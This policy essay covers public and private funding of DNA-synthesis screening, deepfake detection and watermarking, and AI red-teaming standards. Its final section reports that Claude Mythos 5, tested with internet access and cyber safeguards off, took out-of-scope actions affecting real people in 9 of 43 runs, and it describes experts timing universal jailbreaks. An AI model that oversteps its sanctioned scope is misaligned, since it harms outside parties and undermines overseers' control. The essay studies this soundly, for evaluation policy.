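Screening has four steps. The supplier first checks who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason to want synthetic DNA, such as a job in a university laboratory. Software then compares the order with known sequences of concern, stretches of DNA or RNA associated with dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a close match, a biologist reviews the order and may ask the customer what it is for. Finally, the supplier decides whether to make the DNA, refuse, or report the order to the authorities. Under US guidance, suppliers should also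 verify everyone who will receive a sequence of concern and record the transfer, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* from ASPR, the federal agency that prepares for health emergencies.

The software measures similarity, which is only a rough guide to danger. A 2004 US law made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, and covered any virus with at least 85% of the smallpox gene sequence. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* points out that this definition arguably included vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine. Dangerous microbes also share many everyday genes with harmless relatives. A biologist who recognises one of these genes can quickly clear an order for it.

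An unfamiliar sequence is much harder to judge because there is nothing to look up. Someone has to work out which protein it encodes, how that protein folds and what it does in a living cell. One small change can disable a protein, while another protein keeps working after dozens of changes. The effect may also depend on which other genes are present. Biologists still don't know what many natural proteins do, so programs that predict function have a limited number of confirmed examples to learn from.

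### What the industry built by itself

Companies began screening before any government asked them to. Blue Heron Biotech, which John Mulligan founded in 1999, was one of the first. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to test Blackwatch, a program from the Seattle firm Craic Computing that compared orders with the genomes of federally controlled pathogens. Blackwatch didn't send orders to an outside database, so customers' designs stayed confidential.

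Companies had good reason to worry about a scandal. In 2002 scientists in New York made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and in 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought a small fragment of smallpox DNA. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium, which worked with the FBI on a procedure for reporting suspicious orders. The companies wanted to prevent misuse and to influence regulation before a disaster provoked a bad law. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

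In 2009 the industry argued over how much human labour screening needed. A mostly German group proposed that experts search GenBank, the US government's public database of DNA sequences, for the closest match to each order. Expert screening was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, instead proposed comparing orders automatically with a fixed list. Their method was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and they withdrew it within months after criticism from other firms and experts. That November the two companies joined three others to form the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which announced a shared protocol for checking sequences and customers.

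The first US government guidance followed in 2010, and it was not clearly an improvement. It called for screening orders in finer detail than the IGSC did, but considered only the single best match in the database. IGSC members had a person review the whole list of matches, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Officials acknowledged the criticism but said it would be hard to write clear criteria for when a person should review the results further.

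This partly supports Kealey's view that private bodies can agree on standards without the state. But the companies acted partly because they were worried about possible regulation, and they would not have been worried if the government had promised to stay out. Their protocol also bound only the firms that chose to join. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* reported that, as late as 2024, the IGSC audited its members' screening only when they joined.

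### Fun GCAT and the tools that followed

The largest known public attempt to improve the science of DNA synthesis screening began in September 2016, when IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, invited proposals for a programme called Functional Genomic and Computational Assessment of Threats (Fun GCAT). In *Fun GCAT*, IARPA complains that existing screening ignored what DNA does and often needed an expert to follow up. It wanted software that could assess function and reduce the experts' workload. The programme was due to run from April 2017 to October 2020, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts BAA for Functional Genomic and Computational Assessment of Threats*.

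IARPA hired contractors to do the work. Signature Science, a Texas company, won a $2.9 million contract in 2017. Its team later received another $1.9 million for the third phase, in which it worked with the University of Maryland, Rice University and a US branch of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, according to the trade publication ExecutiveBiz. Battelle, a non-profit research contractor in Ohio, won a contract to write threat assessment software, according to *Battelle tapped for IARPA Fun GCAT program* in Intelligence Community News.

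By 2024 suppliers could choose from at least four screening tools. Battelle made ThreatSeq, the defence contractor Raytheon BBN made FAST-NA, and the team at Signature Science and Rice made SeqScreen. All three groups had worked on IARPA's Fun GCAT programme. Aclid came from a private start-up in New York. IARPA had therefore supported the developers of most tools on the market, excluding those suppliers had built for their own use.

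Some of these tools might have existed without public funding, since Blackwatch had shown that a private firm could write matching software. The research on function was less likely to have happened without it. Suppliers were already struggling with the cost of expert review, and few would have paid for years of biology research with uncertain results. IARPA funded the work because it wanted to analyse large sets of DNA data for signs of an accident or attack. The screening industry benefited from research that the government needed for intelligence work, much as Nelson would have expected.

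The programme mainly gave suppliers better software for recognising threats that biologists already understood. It did not solve its hardest problem, predicting what unfamiliar proteins do, which Abel and colleagues still consider open almost ten years later.

Charities then paid for two more tools. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, offers the Common Mechanism, and the SecureDNA Foundation in Basel offers SecureDNA. Both tools were still in beta testing in 2024, and both are free to suppliers. They weaken the argument that only a government would pay for something everyone can use. They also make it harder for a supplier to blame the price of software for not screening, though it would still have to pay people to review the matches.

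*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity foundation. The foundation wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic red-team tests. It can pay for tools and tests to help reach these targets, but it can't compel a supplier to take part.

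### How the field got a shared test

Until recently, nobody could easily compare screening tools. *Workshop Report* (Beal, Carter and colleagues, 2022), which described a meeting on the problem, found no shared materials or methods for testing the tools. Public databases could not simply be used to check the tools' results because many sequences in them are labeled wrongly or ambiguously.

An IGSC working group had four tool developers screen sequences from three groups of controlled organisms, sort the results into common categories and look for disagreements. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* reports that they settled the disagreements by discussion and that the tools took quite different approaches to the task. So the industry could produce a prototype test set by itself, although two of the people who wrote up the 2022 workshop worked for Raytheon BBN, which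 had received IARPA money.

NIST produced the larger test in 2025. According to HDIAC, a US defence information centre, President Biden's 2023 order on AI had given NIST the task of working on screening tools, and NIST then entered a two-year agreement with EBRC to do so. Laird and colleagues include people from Battelle, Raytheon BBN, Signature Science, Rice, Aclid, SecureDNA and IBBIS. These competitors had a government laboratory assess their work and published the results together.

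The test also helped explain why screening tools disagreed. When they disagreed about a sequence, usually only one tool differed from the rest, and NIST could trace the difference to that tool's method or its definition of a sequence of concern. More research may fix a faulty method, but resolving a difference in definitions requires people to agree on what they are trying to stop. A public laboratory is well placed to bring them together.

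### Microsoft's study of AI-designed proteins

The best example of privately led research on screening came from Microsoft. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, describes a red-team test of screening software. The researchers used open-source AI to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. The systems failed to flag thousands of the variants.

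The researchers worked with the companies involved to update the software, and suppliers then adopted the new versions. Detection improved greatly, and the updated systems caught an average of about 97% of the variants that the researchers predicted were most likely to work like the original proteins. The whole study took place on computers, so nobody had checked these predictions by making the proteins.

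The variants were all redesigns of proteins that biologists already knew were dangerous. One of the outside experts quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which entirely new proteins might be harmful is a significant challenge for the future. AI design is moving towards such proteins. The first working genomes written by AI, for viruses that infect bacteria, appeared in September 2025. *ADAPT*, a proposal for a programme to detect AI-enabled biological threats, says these genomes were similar enough to natural ones for existing screening to recognise, but that screening rules were not written with such designs in mind.

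Microsoft's involvement is evidence that companies sometimes pay for safety research that benefits everyone. It doesn't depend on selling DNA or screening software for its income, but it helped improve the products of firms that do. However, public money had helped create a small group of specialists whom Microsoft could call on. Eight of the study's 12 authors also worked on NIST's test, and several of them came from Battelle and Raytheon BBN, where IARPA had paid for earlier research.

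Microsoft did not promise to repeat the exercise every time design software improves. Integrated DNA Technologies, a supplier that took part, concluded that the industry needs to keep testing its tools against new AI-designed proteins. A company can do this once for publicity or out of public spirit, but doing it every year requires a regular budget, much as a public health laboratory does.

### Why better detection is hard to sell

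Suppliers may pay for some improvements to screening and not for others, as an invented example shows. Suppose they receive a million orders a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and their software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless orders, or about 10,000. If each review costs $50, suppliers spend roughly $500,000 a year to find at most 10 dangerous orders.

Even if the software catches all 10, only about one flagged order in 1,000 is dangerous. As with the image detectors, this is because the base rate (the share of all orders that are dangerous) is low, at one in 100,000.

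Now suppose that 10 suppliers of equal size share the market, so each spends $50,000 a year on reviews. For $3 million, a software firm could develop a tool that cuts the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, saving each supplier $45,000 a year. That is far too little to justify one supplier developing the tool alone, but together the suppliers would save $450,000 a year and recover the cost in under seven years. The software firm might be able to sell the tool to all of them.

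Suppose instead that the $3 million tool produces as many false alarms as the old software but catches two dangerous orders a year that the old software missed. Each missed order has a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to an outbreak that costs $100 billion, so the tool is worth $20 million a year to the public. Each of the 10 suppliers, however, would receive one of those orders only about every five years. If an outbreak would bankrupt a supplier worth $500 million, the tool saves that supplier an average of $10,000 a year. All 10 suppliers together would need 30 years to recover the cost, so even a well-organised consortium would probably turn the tool down.

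The real numbers are unknown, and a different guess about the risk would greatly change the estimated public benefit. The difference in incentives is more certain. A supplier pays for every false alarm, while strangers suffer most of the harm from a dangerous order it misses. The 2009 dispute fits this pattern, since the two big manufacturers' proposal would have saved money on human review but made screening less thorough.

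The two kinds of improvement overlap, because software that predicts a gene's function could automatically clear harmless genes as well as detect disguised dangerous ones. Suppliers would therefore have some reason to help pay for it, but less reason to fund the part that deals with dangerous sequences nobody has yet tried to order.

### The rules in late 2026

For most of this history, no rule required suppliers to screen orders. The 2024 US framework was meant to change that for federally funded research from April 2025, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the non-profit that set up IBBIS.

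Under the new policy, anyone with federal funding for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with software that NIST has verified. The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The rules also cover new benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

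The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and gives suppliers a strong reason to use screening, but much depends on whether NIST is ready. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, verify the software and red-team both the software and the suppliers. These duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Wang Fang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, an article on the new US rules, reports that the government did not provide enough money for this public work. Drew Endy of Stanford University told reporters that NIST had a great deal to do in a short time and might not get the funds.

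| Measure | Whom it covers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Federally funded researchers and their suppliers | Issued November 2026; full effect October 2027 |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Private suppliers and customers as well | Introduced January 2026 |
| ISO 20688-2:2024 | Firms that choose to follow the standard | Published 2024 |
| UK screening guidance | Suppliers and users, voluntarily | Published October 2024 |
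| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that roughly three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) puts the US share of worldwide purchases at around 30% to 40%. If federally funded customers bought in proportion to their numbers, the policy would apply directly to between 23% and 30% of world purchases. The true share may well be lower, because drug companies are among the biggest buyers. Suppliers may decide to screen everyone because running two systems is inconvenient, but those that serve only private customers have little reason to start screening.

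Congress could close that gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, and the House has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier and directs NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences. Several large suppliers support a general screening requirement, which AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues would give them an advantage over competitors that don't screen. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large firms can also cope with new rules more easily than small ones, so a badly written law might protect the large firms from competition. Public NIST standards would reduce that risk by helping outside screening firms serve suppliers that can't build their own systems.

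Rules elsewhere are uneven. The British guidance resembles earlier American guidance but does not make funding conditional on compliance. The EU proposal would go further than current US policy, with audits of suppliers and fines of up to 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. China has no national policy on screening, although some of its largest suppliers, including BGI, have joined the IGSC.

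### Missing science and missing obligations

In December 2006 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended common screening standards and told the government to tie research funding to the use of suppliers that followed them. The new policy will do this in full almost 21 years later. This was the slowest part of the history, though it needed no scientific discovery. Better screening tools arrived in the meantime, but the board's proposal did not depend on them because suppliers already had software that could recognise well-known pathogens.

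The board thought suitable rules would be hard to write because scientists disagreed about how to define sequences of concern and how best to screen for them. NIST's results show that some of that disagreement persists, but the tools agree on most clear cases. A government could have required suppliers to check for those while experts argued about the rest. The lack of a shared test was a better excuse for delay, and Mehta and Hopkins warn against requiring screening without sound measurements. That excuse had largely gone by June 2025, when EBRC advised the government in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025) to require an independent assessment of suppliers' basic sequence screening by 1 January 2026.

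The screening requirement also helped bring about the research. NIST took on its work with EBRC because of the same 2023 order that made screening a condition of federal funding, which meant officials needed a way to judge suppliers. If the government had acted on the board's advice in 2006, it would probably have had to pay for a test set years earlier.

A strict requirement would not push suppliers to invent ways to screen for unfamiliar proteins, as it pushed carmakers to invent, because inspectors have no equivalent of the tailpipe test. Creating such a test would take a great deal of laboratory evidence about what different proteins do. Suppliers would gain little from paying for that evidence, and some of it would be too dangerous to publish, which makes it hard to sell. The case for public funding is strongest here. Meanwhile, NIST could start with redesigned versions of known toxins,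 which the updated software can already catch in most cases.

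## What public research did for detecting AI-generated content

DNA screening software can compare an order with a list of known threats, but nobody can list every deepfake. A detector therefore has to classify new material, often from a generator released after the detector was. The US military has funded research on this problem for about a decade, and other public bodies have tested the results.

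### How a detector reaches a verdict

Most detectors are classifiers, programs that learn small differences between real and AI-made images from large numbers of labelled examples. In early deepfake videos, people sometimes blinked oddly, or the lighting didn't match across the picture. AI images can also contain noise patterns that a camera would not produce. Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission, explains that these traces differ enough between models for some classifiers to identify which one made an image.

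A detector gives each item a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which an item counts as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items as fake. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

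A detector can have a respectable AUC and still be of little practical use. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested the products of their own company, BitMind, on deepfakes shared online in 2024. The video detector had an AUC of 0.822, but when they set it to wrongly flag only 1% of real videos, it caught 24% of the fakes. A website that checks mostly genuine videos needs a threshold about that strict, for the same reason that DNA suppliers need few false alarms.

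### Why detectors go out of date

A classifier learns whatever traces separate real from fake in its training examples, and the next generator may not leave the same ones. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that two video detectors were on average 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, the technology behind OpenAI's Sora. After further training on a collection that included such videos, the gap shrank to about 5%, so the newer fakes did have detectable traces that the detectors had not yet learned.

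Detection also gets harder when websites compress and shrink images to save space, which can blur the fine patterns that a detector relies on. BitMind's image detector had an AUC of 0.936 on one set of original images, 0.855 after they were compressed and 0.799 after they were shrunk. But it scored 0.996 on faces that had been through an enhancement tool, perhaps because the tool left traces of its own.

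Editing can make fakes harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues found that audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, which forgers often add. Video detectors were 31% less accurate when a video showed some altered faces and some real ones, because most are built on the assumption that a fake video is fake throughout. People made these edits without a particular detector in mind, but someone who wants to fool a detector can add a little blur or noise until its score drops.

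### Marking content at the source

Provenance marking avoids some of this guesswork because the generator labels its own output. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, the software attaches a record of how it made the image. It then computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the image, and digitally signs the record and the hash. A website can check the signature against a list of trusted signers and tell users that the image came from AI.

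The signature shows who sealed the record and whether anyone has changed it since, but C2PA does not require anyone to check that the record is true. Fritz also criticises the standard for accepting signatures based on expired or revoked certificates. The more common problem is that the record gets lost. It often takes up more than 10 kilobytes, sometimes more than the image itself, and many websites strip such data out to save space or protect privacy. Without the record, the checking software cannot tell an AI image from one that was never labelled.

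A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. In the most advanced systems, one neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels and another learns to recognise them, even after compression or cropping. Google's SynthID is the best-known example, though Google had not published enough for Fritz to explain exactly how it works on images and video. A forger can still use another AI model to redraw the picture, and Fritz finds it difficult to imagine a watermark that would fully survive this. A forger might also add a watermark to a real photograph to make people think it is fake.

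Neither technique catches someone whose generator does not mark its output. Powerful video models are free to download, and their users can leave out any marking. *DF26* ran three such models on a single high-end chip, and each video took between 3 and 33 minutes to make.

Companies led the development of these marks. Adobe, Microsoft, Intel, Arm and Truepic worked on C2PA with the BBC, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on transparency. The companies had commercial reasons to cooperate, because a mark is more useful when more websites can read it, and it lets a developer show which images came from its model. No developer has the same reason to pay for a tool that detects fakes made with another developer's model.

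### DARPA's two programmes

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for much of the early work on detecting unmarked fakes. Its Media Forensics (MediFor) programme began before most people had heard of deepfakes and dealt with all kinds of doctored images. According to DARPA's *Media Forensics*, existing tools checked only some signs of tampering and could not handle large numbers of files. The agency wanted a single automated system without these limits.

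MediFor's researchers built tools to look for inconsistent pixels, violations of the laws of physics, and conflicts with other information about the event. Each tool gave an image or video an integrity score, and another program combined the scores so that analysts could start with the most suspicious files. The researchers also recorded how prominent people such as the president move their heads and faces, and built software to compare those habits with the movements in a suspect video, according to GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*.

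The programme ended in fiscal 2021. DARPA had concluded that a forger with a little more data or computing power could often fool detectors that rely on statistical traces, so the programme's successor, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), looked for mistakes of meaning. Generators of the time made such mistakes, for example by giving a face mismatched earrings. DARPA's *SemaFor* explains that a forger has to get every detail right to escape a defender who needs to find only one mistake. SemaFor also aimed to work out who had made a fake and whether they meant harm. Judging intent is arguably the most useful of these tasks and certainly the hardest, because a parody and a fraud may use the same software.

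The published costs are incomplete. DARPA spent $68 million on digital forensics over two years, according to a Canadian Broadcasting Corporation report cited by Futurism. For SemaFor alone, the agency requested $18 million for fiscal 2024, $4 million less than Congress had provided the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2023). The $18 million request is large for the field and would pay for 18 of the largest awards in the 2026 fund for multi-agent safety.

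It is hard to say how well the tools worked. In *Synthetic Media in the Information Battlespace*, Cassani and Bautista report on 111 evaluation tasks covering text, images, audio and video, and describe both strengths and vulnerabilities. Cassani led the programme's testing at Aptima, a Massachusetts company. DARPA later gave Aptima a contract to turn SemaFor's research into commercial products, according to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*. Aptima now has an interest in selling the tools it tested, which is a good reason to have another organisation test the products.

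The contract is one of several attempts to put the research to use outside the laboratory. DARPA expected military commands and intelligence agencies to take over MediFor's tools, but these organizations have little reason to tell the public how useful the tools are. In March 2024 DARPA announced a free catalogue of software from SemaFor and an open competition, AI FORCE, to detect AI-generated images (DARPA 2024). According to DARPA's *Furthering Deepfake Defenses*, the Digital Safety Research Institute later took over the competition and agreed to award research grants. By the end of 2024 DARPA was also working with a major news outlet and a company that serves Hollywood. But it was still holding workshops to find out what commercial uses the technology might have, about eight years after MediFor's first evaluation (DARPA 2024).

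The best recent detectors mostly use a different approach from the one SemaFor favored. Miyachi and Uys explain that developers now usually start with a large, general-purpose vision model and adapt it to spot fakes. BitMind's image detector combines four of these models, including OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv3, neither of which was built to catch deepfakes. SemaFor may still have trained people or produced ideas that helped, but the private research that mattered most seems to have been a by-product of making AI better at understanding images.

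Hany Farid, a computer scientist who specialises in digital forensics, told the Canadian broadcaster that a forger will always be able to make a convincing fake. DARPA's money could still have been well spent if it made forgery slower or more expensive. To find out whether it did, someone would have to test detectors repeatedly on the latest fakes.

### What NIST measured

NIST ran annual evaluations for MediFor from 2016 to 2020. It defined the tasks, built the test sets and scored the entries. Lee, Yates and colleagues (2020) report in *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)* that 25 teams took part in 2018. By the end of the 2020–2021 evaluation, NIST had released its data to more than 500 people and 200 organisations in 26 countries and regions.

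After MediFor, NIST opened the evaluations to anyone in the world but did not pay entrants. In 2020–2021, 194 researchers received the data and 56 participants registered, yet the public results in NIST's *Open Media Forensics Challenge* list only a handful of teams, and none for detecting altered videos or spliced images. A company whose product might do badly has little to gain from entering, and NIST's rules barred even successful entrants from advertising their rank.

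| Task | Best AUC | Fakes caught when wrongly flagging 5% of real items |
|---|---|---|
| Finding altered images | 0.99 | 97% |
| Finding deepfake videos | 0.82 | 60% |
| Finding deepfake images | 0.69 | 21% |

These figures reflect the age of the test more than the state of the art. A video detector submitted in June 2024 was still tested on about 100 videos from the 2018 evaluation. A good score showed that it could catch six-year-old fakes, while a bad score might only have meant that its developers had trained it on newer material. NIST has since closed the evaluation.

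Its replacement, NIST GenAI, has a better design. Some teams submit generators and others submit detectors, so the test can use fakes from recent systems without NIST having to make them all. The first pilot, in 2024, used summaries written by people and by AI. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, by Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), reported the results the following June. *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Generators*, by Awad, Iyer and colleagues (2025), describes a later pilot that covered only images made entirely by AI. It left out real photographs in which AI has replaced one face, a kind of fake that detectors find especially difficult. NIST scheduled new challenges on text and image watermarks for October 2026, with images and audio to come later.

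Private organizations have run tests too. Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019–2020 encouraged researchers to build video detectors, and researchers still use its data. On those videos, BitMind's specialist detector for faces reached an AUC of 0.947 in 2026, compared with 0.843 for a leading academic method. As with NIST's old videos, this mostly shows that fakes from 2020 are no longer very hard to detect.

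### Deepfakes that people really shared

Most test sets contain fakes that researchers made for testing. Chandra and colleagues instead collected material that people encountered in 2024 and suspected was fake. Much of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free non-profit service that journalists and fact-checkers used to check suspicious posts. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labelled the items as real or fake by tracing original sources and looking for signs of AI, and left out items they could not classify.

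The researchers then tried nine free detectors that had performed very well on older tests. Average AUC fell by 48% for audio and 45% for images. The paper reports a 50% fall for video, but the scores in its results work out to about 41%. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector that starts near 1 and loses half its score can no longer tell real from fake. The best of the nine scored 0.63.

| Material | Average AUC of free detectors on older tests | On Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best commercial detector on Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
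|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

Commercial detectors did much better, but none reached 90% accuracy, which the researchers thought achievable because their own labellers rarely disagreed. The audio result probably overstates accuracy, because when the labellers could not trace a recording's source, they called it fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed. The collection was harder than everyday material, because people rarely send obvious fakes to a checking service.

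Retraining produced the most useful result for a public funder. Chandra and colleagues trained the free detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. One video detector's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.82, and its accuracy reached 75%, close to the 78% of the best commercial product. Free audio detectors also nearly caught up with commercial ones. Image detectors improved much less, perhaps because there were too few images to learn from. The researchers concluded that commercial firms might owe their lead mainly to better training data. If so, a government that paid for fresh, shared examples could help every developer, including those too small to collect their own.

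Camp.org, a charity, funded this collection. The collection is a good example of what private donors can do without the state, but it covers only one year. Chandra and colleagues warned that such collections go out of date quickly and that checking each item by hand is expensive.

By 2026 newer products had caught up with the 2024 fakes. BitMind's image detector scored 0.915 on the collection, slightly above the best commercial result from 2024, and its video detector also did slightly better than its predecessors. However, BitMind tested its own products, which came out about 16 months after the commercial versions tested in December 2024. *DF26* and *LAION-Mobile* found that the earlier pattern had returned on newer fakes. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, a review from September 2026, describes a smaller gap for one detector, which scores about 99% on controlled test sets and 80–81% on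 deepfakes gathered from the internet.

### A test that stays up to date

A detector becomes less useful over time if it isn't updated. Miyachi and Uys compared successive versions of BitMind's detectors on material from generators that the older versions had never seen. The AUC for images rose from 0.842 with a November version to 0.902 with one from April 2026. The newer version had learned from more recent fakes, which a detector cannot do once its research programme has ended.

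BitMind keeps its detector up to date by running a permanent contest that rewards some participants for producing fakes and others for detecting them. The organisers refresh the test material roughly every four hours, and no government programme works nearly that fast. A private firm can therefore keep a detector up to date as long as customers will pay for it. But BitMind also needs customers to believe its results, and a customer comparing five suppliers cannot rely on a test that one of them designed.

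This credibility problem gives public money a narrower but more lasting purpose than trying to invent the best detector. A public body could collect new fakes every few months, keep some of them secret and publish every supplier's error rates. Regularly updating the tests is worth more than any single test set because, without new material, shared data lose their value almost as quickly as detectors do, as NIST's 2018 videos showed.

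This work need not cost much compared with SemaFor. *DF26* used free models to make 1,626 videos in about 440 hours of computing on high-end chips, and used paid access to the commercial models. Finding and labelling real-life deepfakes takes much more staff time, but TrueMedia had only seven labellers. It is harder to get a government to fund the same unglamorous work every year, because a new programme or a prize makes a better announcement.

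The UK government announced in February 2026 that it was working with Microsoft, other technology companies and academics on a framework for evaluating deepfake detectors, which it would use to set clear expectations for industry. The partners include the tax authority and the Alan Turing Institute, according to the government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*. The week before the announcement, the government funded a four-day challenge, hosted by Microsoft, in which more than 350 people tried to tell real material from fake under time pressure.

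Testing detectors on real problems such as fraud should make the results more relevant than another laboratory score. The government plans to complete its framework and then use it to set standards, but it will need to keep updating the fakes used in the tests, because a set fixed in 2026 would be poor evidence about a detector sold in 2028. It also needs to publish results for named products, including any from Microsoft, or buyers will learn little. *UK's 'world-first' deepfake detection framework unlikely to stop the fakes, says expert* reports that the Home Office did not answer The Register's request for a timetable. The expert, Kolochenko, also makes the reasonable point that respectable websites will often remove a suspected fake without scientific proof, and that anonymous ones may ignore such proof.

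### What EU law now demands

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark the images, video, audio and text it produces in a form that software can read. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on sale had until 2 December to comply. Breaking it can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. AI that only helps with standard editing is exempt.

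The law requires the marks to be effective, robust, reliable and readable across different systems, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". This makes it less demanding than the US exhaust limits, which carmakers had to meet with technology that did not yet exist. A provider whose watermark disappears when someone crops a picture can argue that nobody knows how to do better. How strict the rule is therefore depends on the state of the research and on who measures it.

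A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail. Signatories combine several kinds of marking, including digitally signed records, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). They must also provide a tool for checking their marks and test their systems before release (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Signing makes it easier to show compliance, because a company that chooses another method has to prove to regulators that that method is adequate.

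Watermarks are much easier to test than detectors, so testing them could become content detection's closest equivalent to a tailpipe test. An inspector could take 1,000 images from a provider's own system, compress them, crop them to 80% of their size and use a checking tool to count how many watermarks survive. The same tool should find no watermarks in 1,000 ordinary photographs. Fritz suggests such tests but reports that researchers have no common benchmark for watermarks and almost no experience of how people attack them in real use. The Commission paid for Fritz's review and two companion studies on text and audio, which cost far less than running such tests every year would. NIST's watermark challenge could supply part of what European regulators lack.

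Regulators will also need ways to catch people who remove the marks or never add them. The Act requires users of AI to disclose most deepfakes, and Fritz points out that a forensic detector may be the only way to find someone who deliberately breaks that rule. But the code makes forensic detection optional for AI providers. The law therefore gives them a strong reason to pay for better watermarks and a much weaker one to pay for detecting unmarked fakes.

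## What public research did for red-teaming standards

Red teams look for failures that nobody has listed yet, so they have no measure as simple as counting the watermarks that survive. If a team finds no failures, the model may be robust, or the testers may have been unskilled, rushed or unlucky. A standard can specify the conditions of the search so that results can be compared. Public bodies in Britain and the United States have spent about three years on tools and tests that help with this.

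### What a standard has to fix

| Element | What the standard must settle | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The exact outcome that counts as a failure | One team tests for insults and another for help with weapons |
| Attacker | The testers' skill, their access to the model and the time they have | A novice's afternoon counts the same as a specialist's month |
| Attempts | How many tries the testers get, and whether they may learn from failed ones | The team that tries hardest makes the model look worst |
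| Scoring | Who or what judges success, how often the judge errs, and how refusals count | The same answers produce different scores |
| Reporting | What the testers publish, including failed attempts and changes to the plan | Readers see only the most flattering result |

Red teams can measure a model's safeguards by how long they take to break. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on research on more than 30 frontier systems, gives the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, although the experts could still get past some safeguards on every system. Hours are easier to interpret than a success rate because a government can consider whether a particular kind of criminal has that much time and skill. But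 a less experienced team would take longer and make the same model look safer, so a standard based on time would need a way to calibrate the testers, perhaps by having every team attack the same older model first.

The access testers have determines what a red-teaming result measures. When AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, the model had an internet connection and its cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This result does not give the rate for models on general release, which have those safeguards. AISI no longer connects its cyber tests to the internet by default, so a repeat today would not be comparable. The rate is also imprecise because there were so few runs. If the runs were independent,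 the observed 21% is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 35%.

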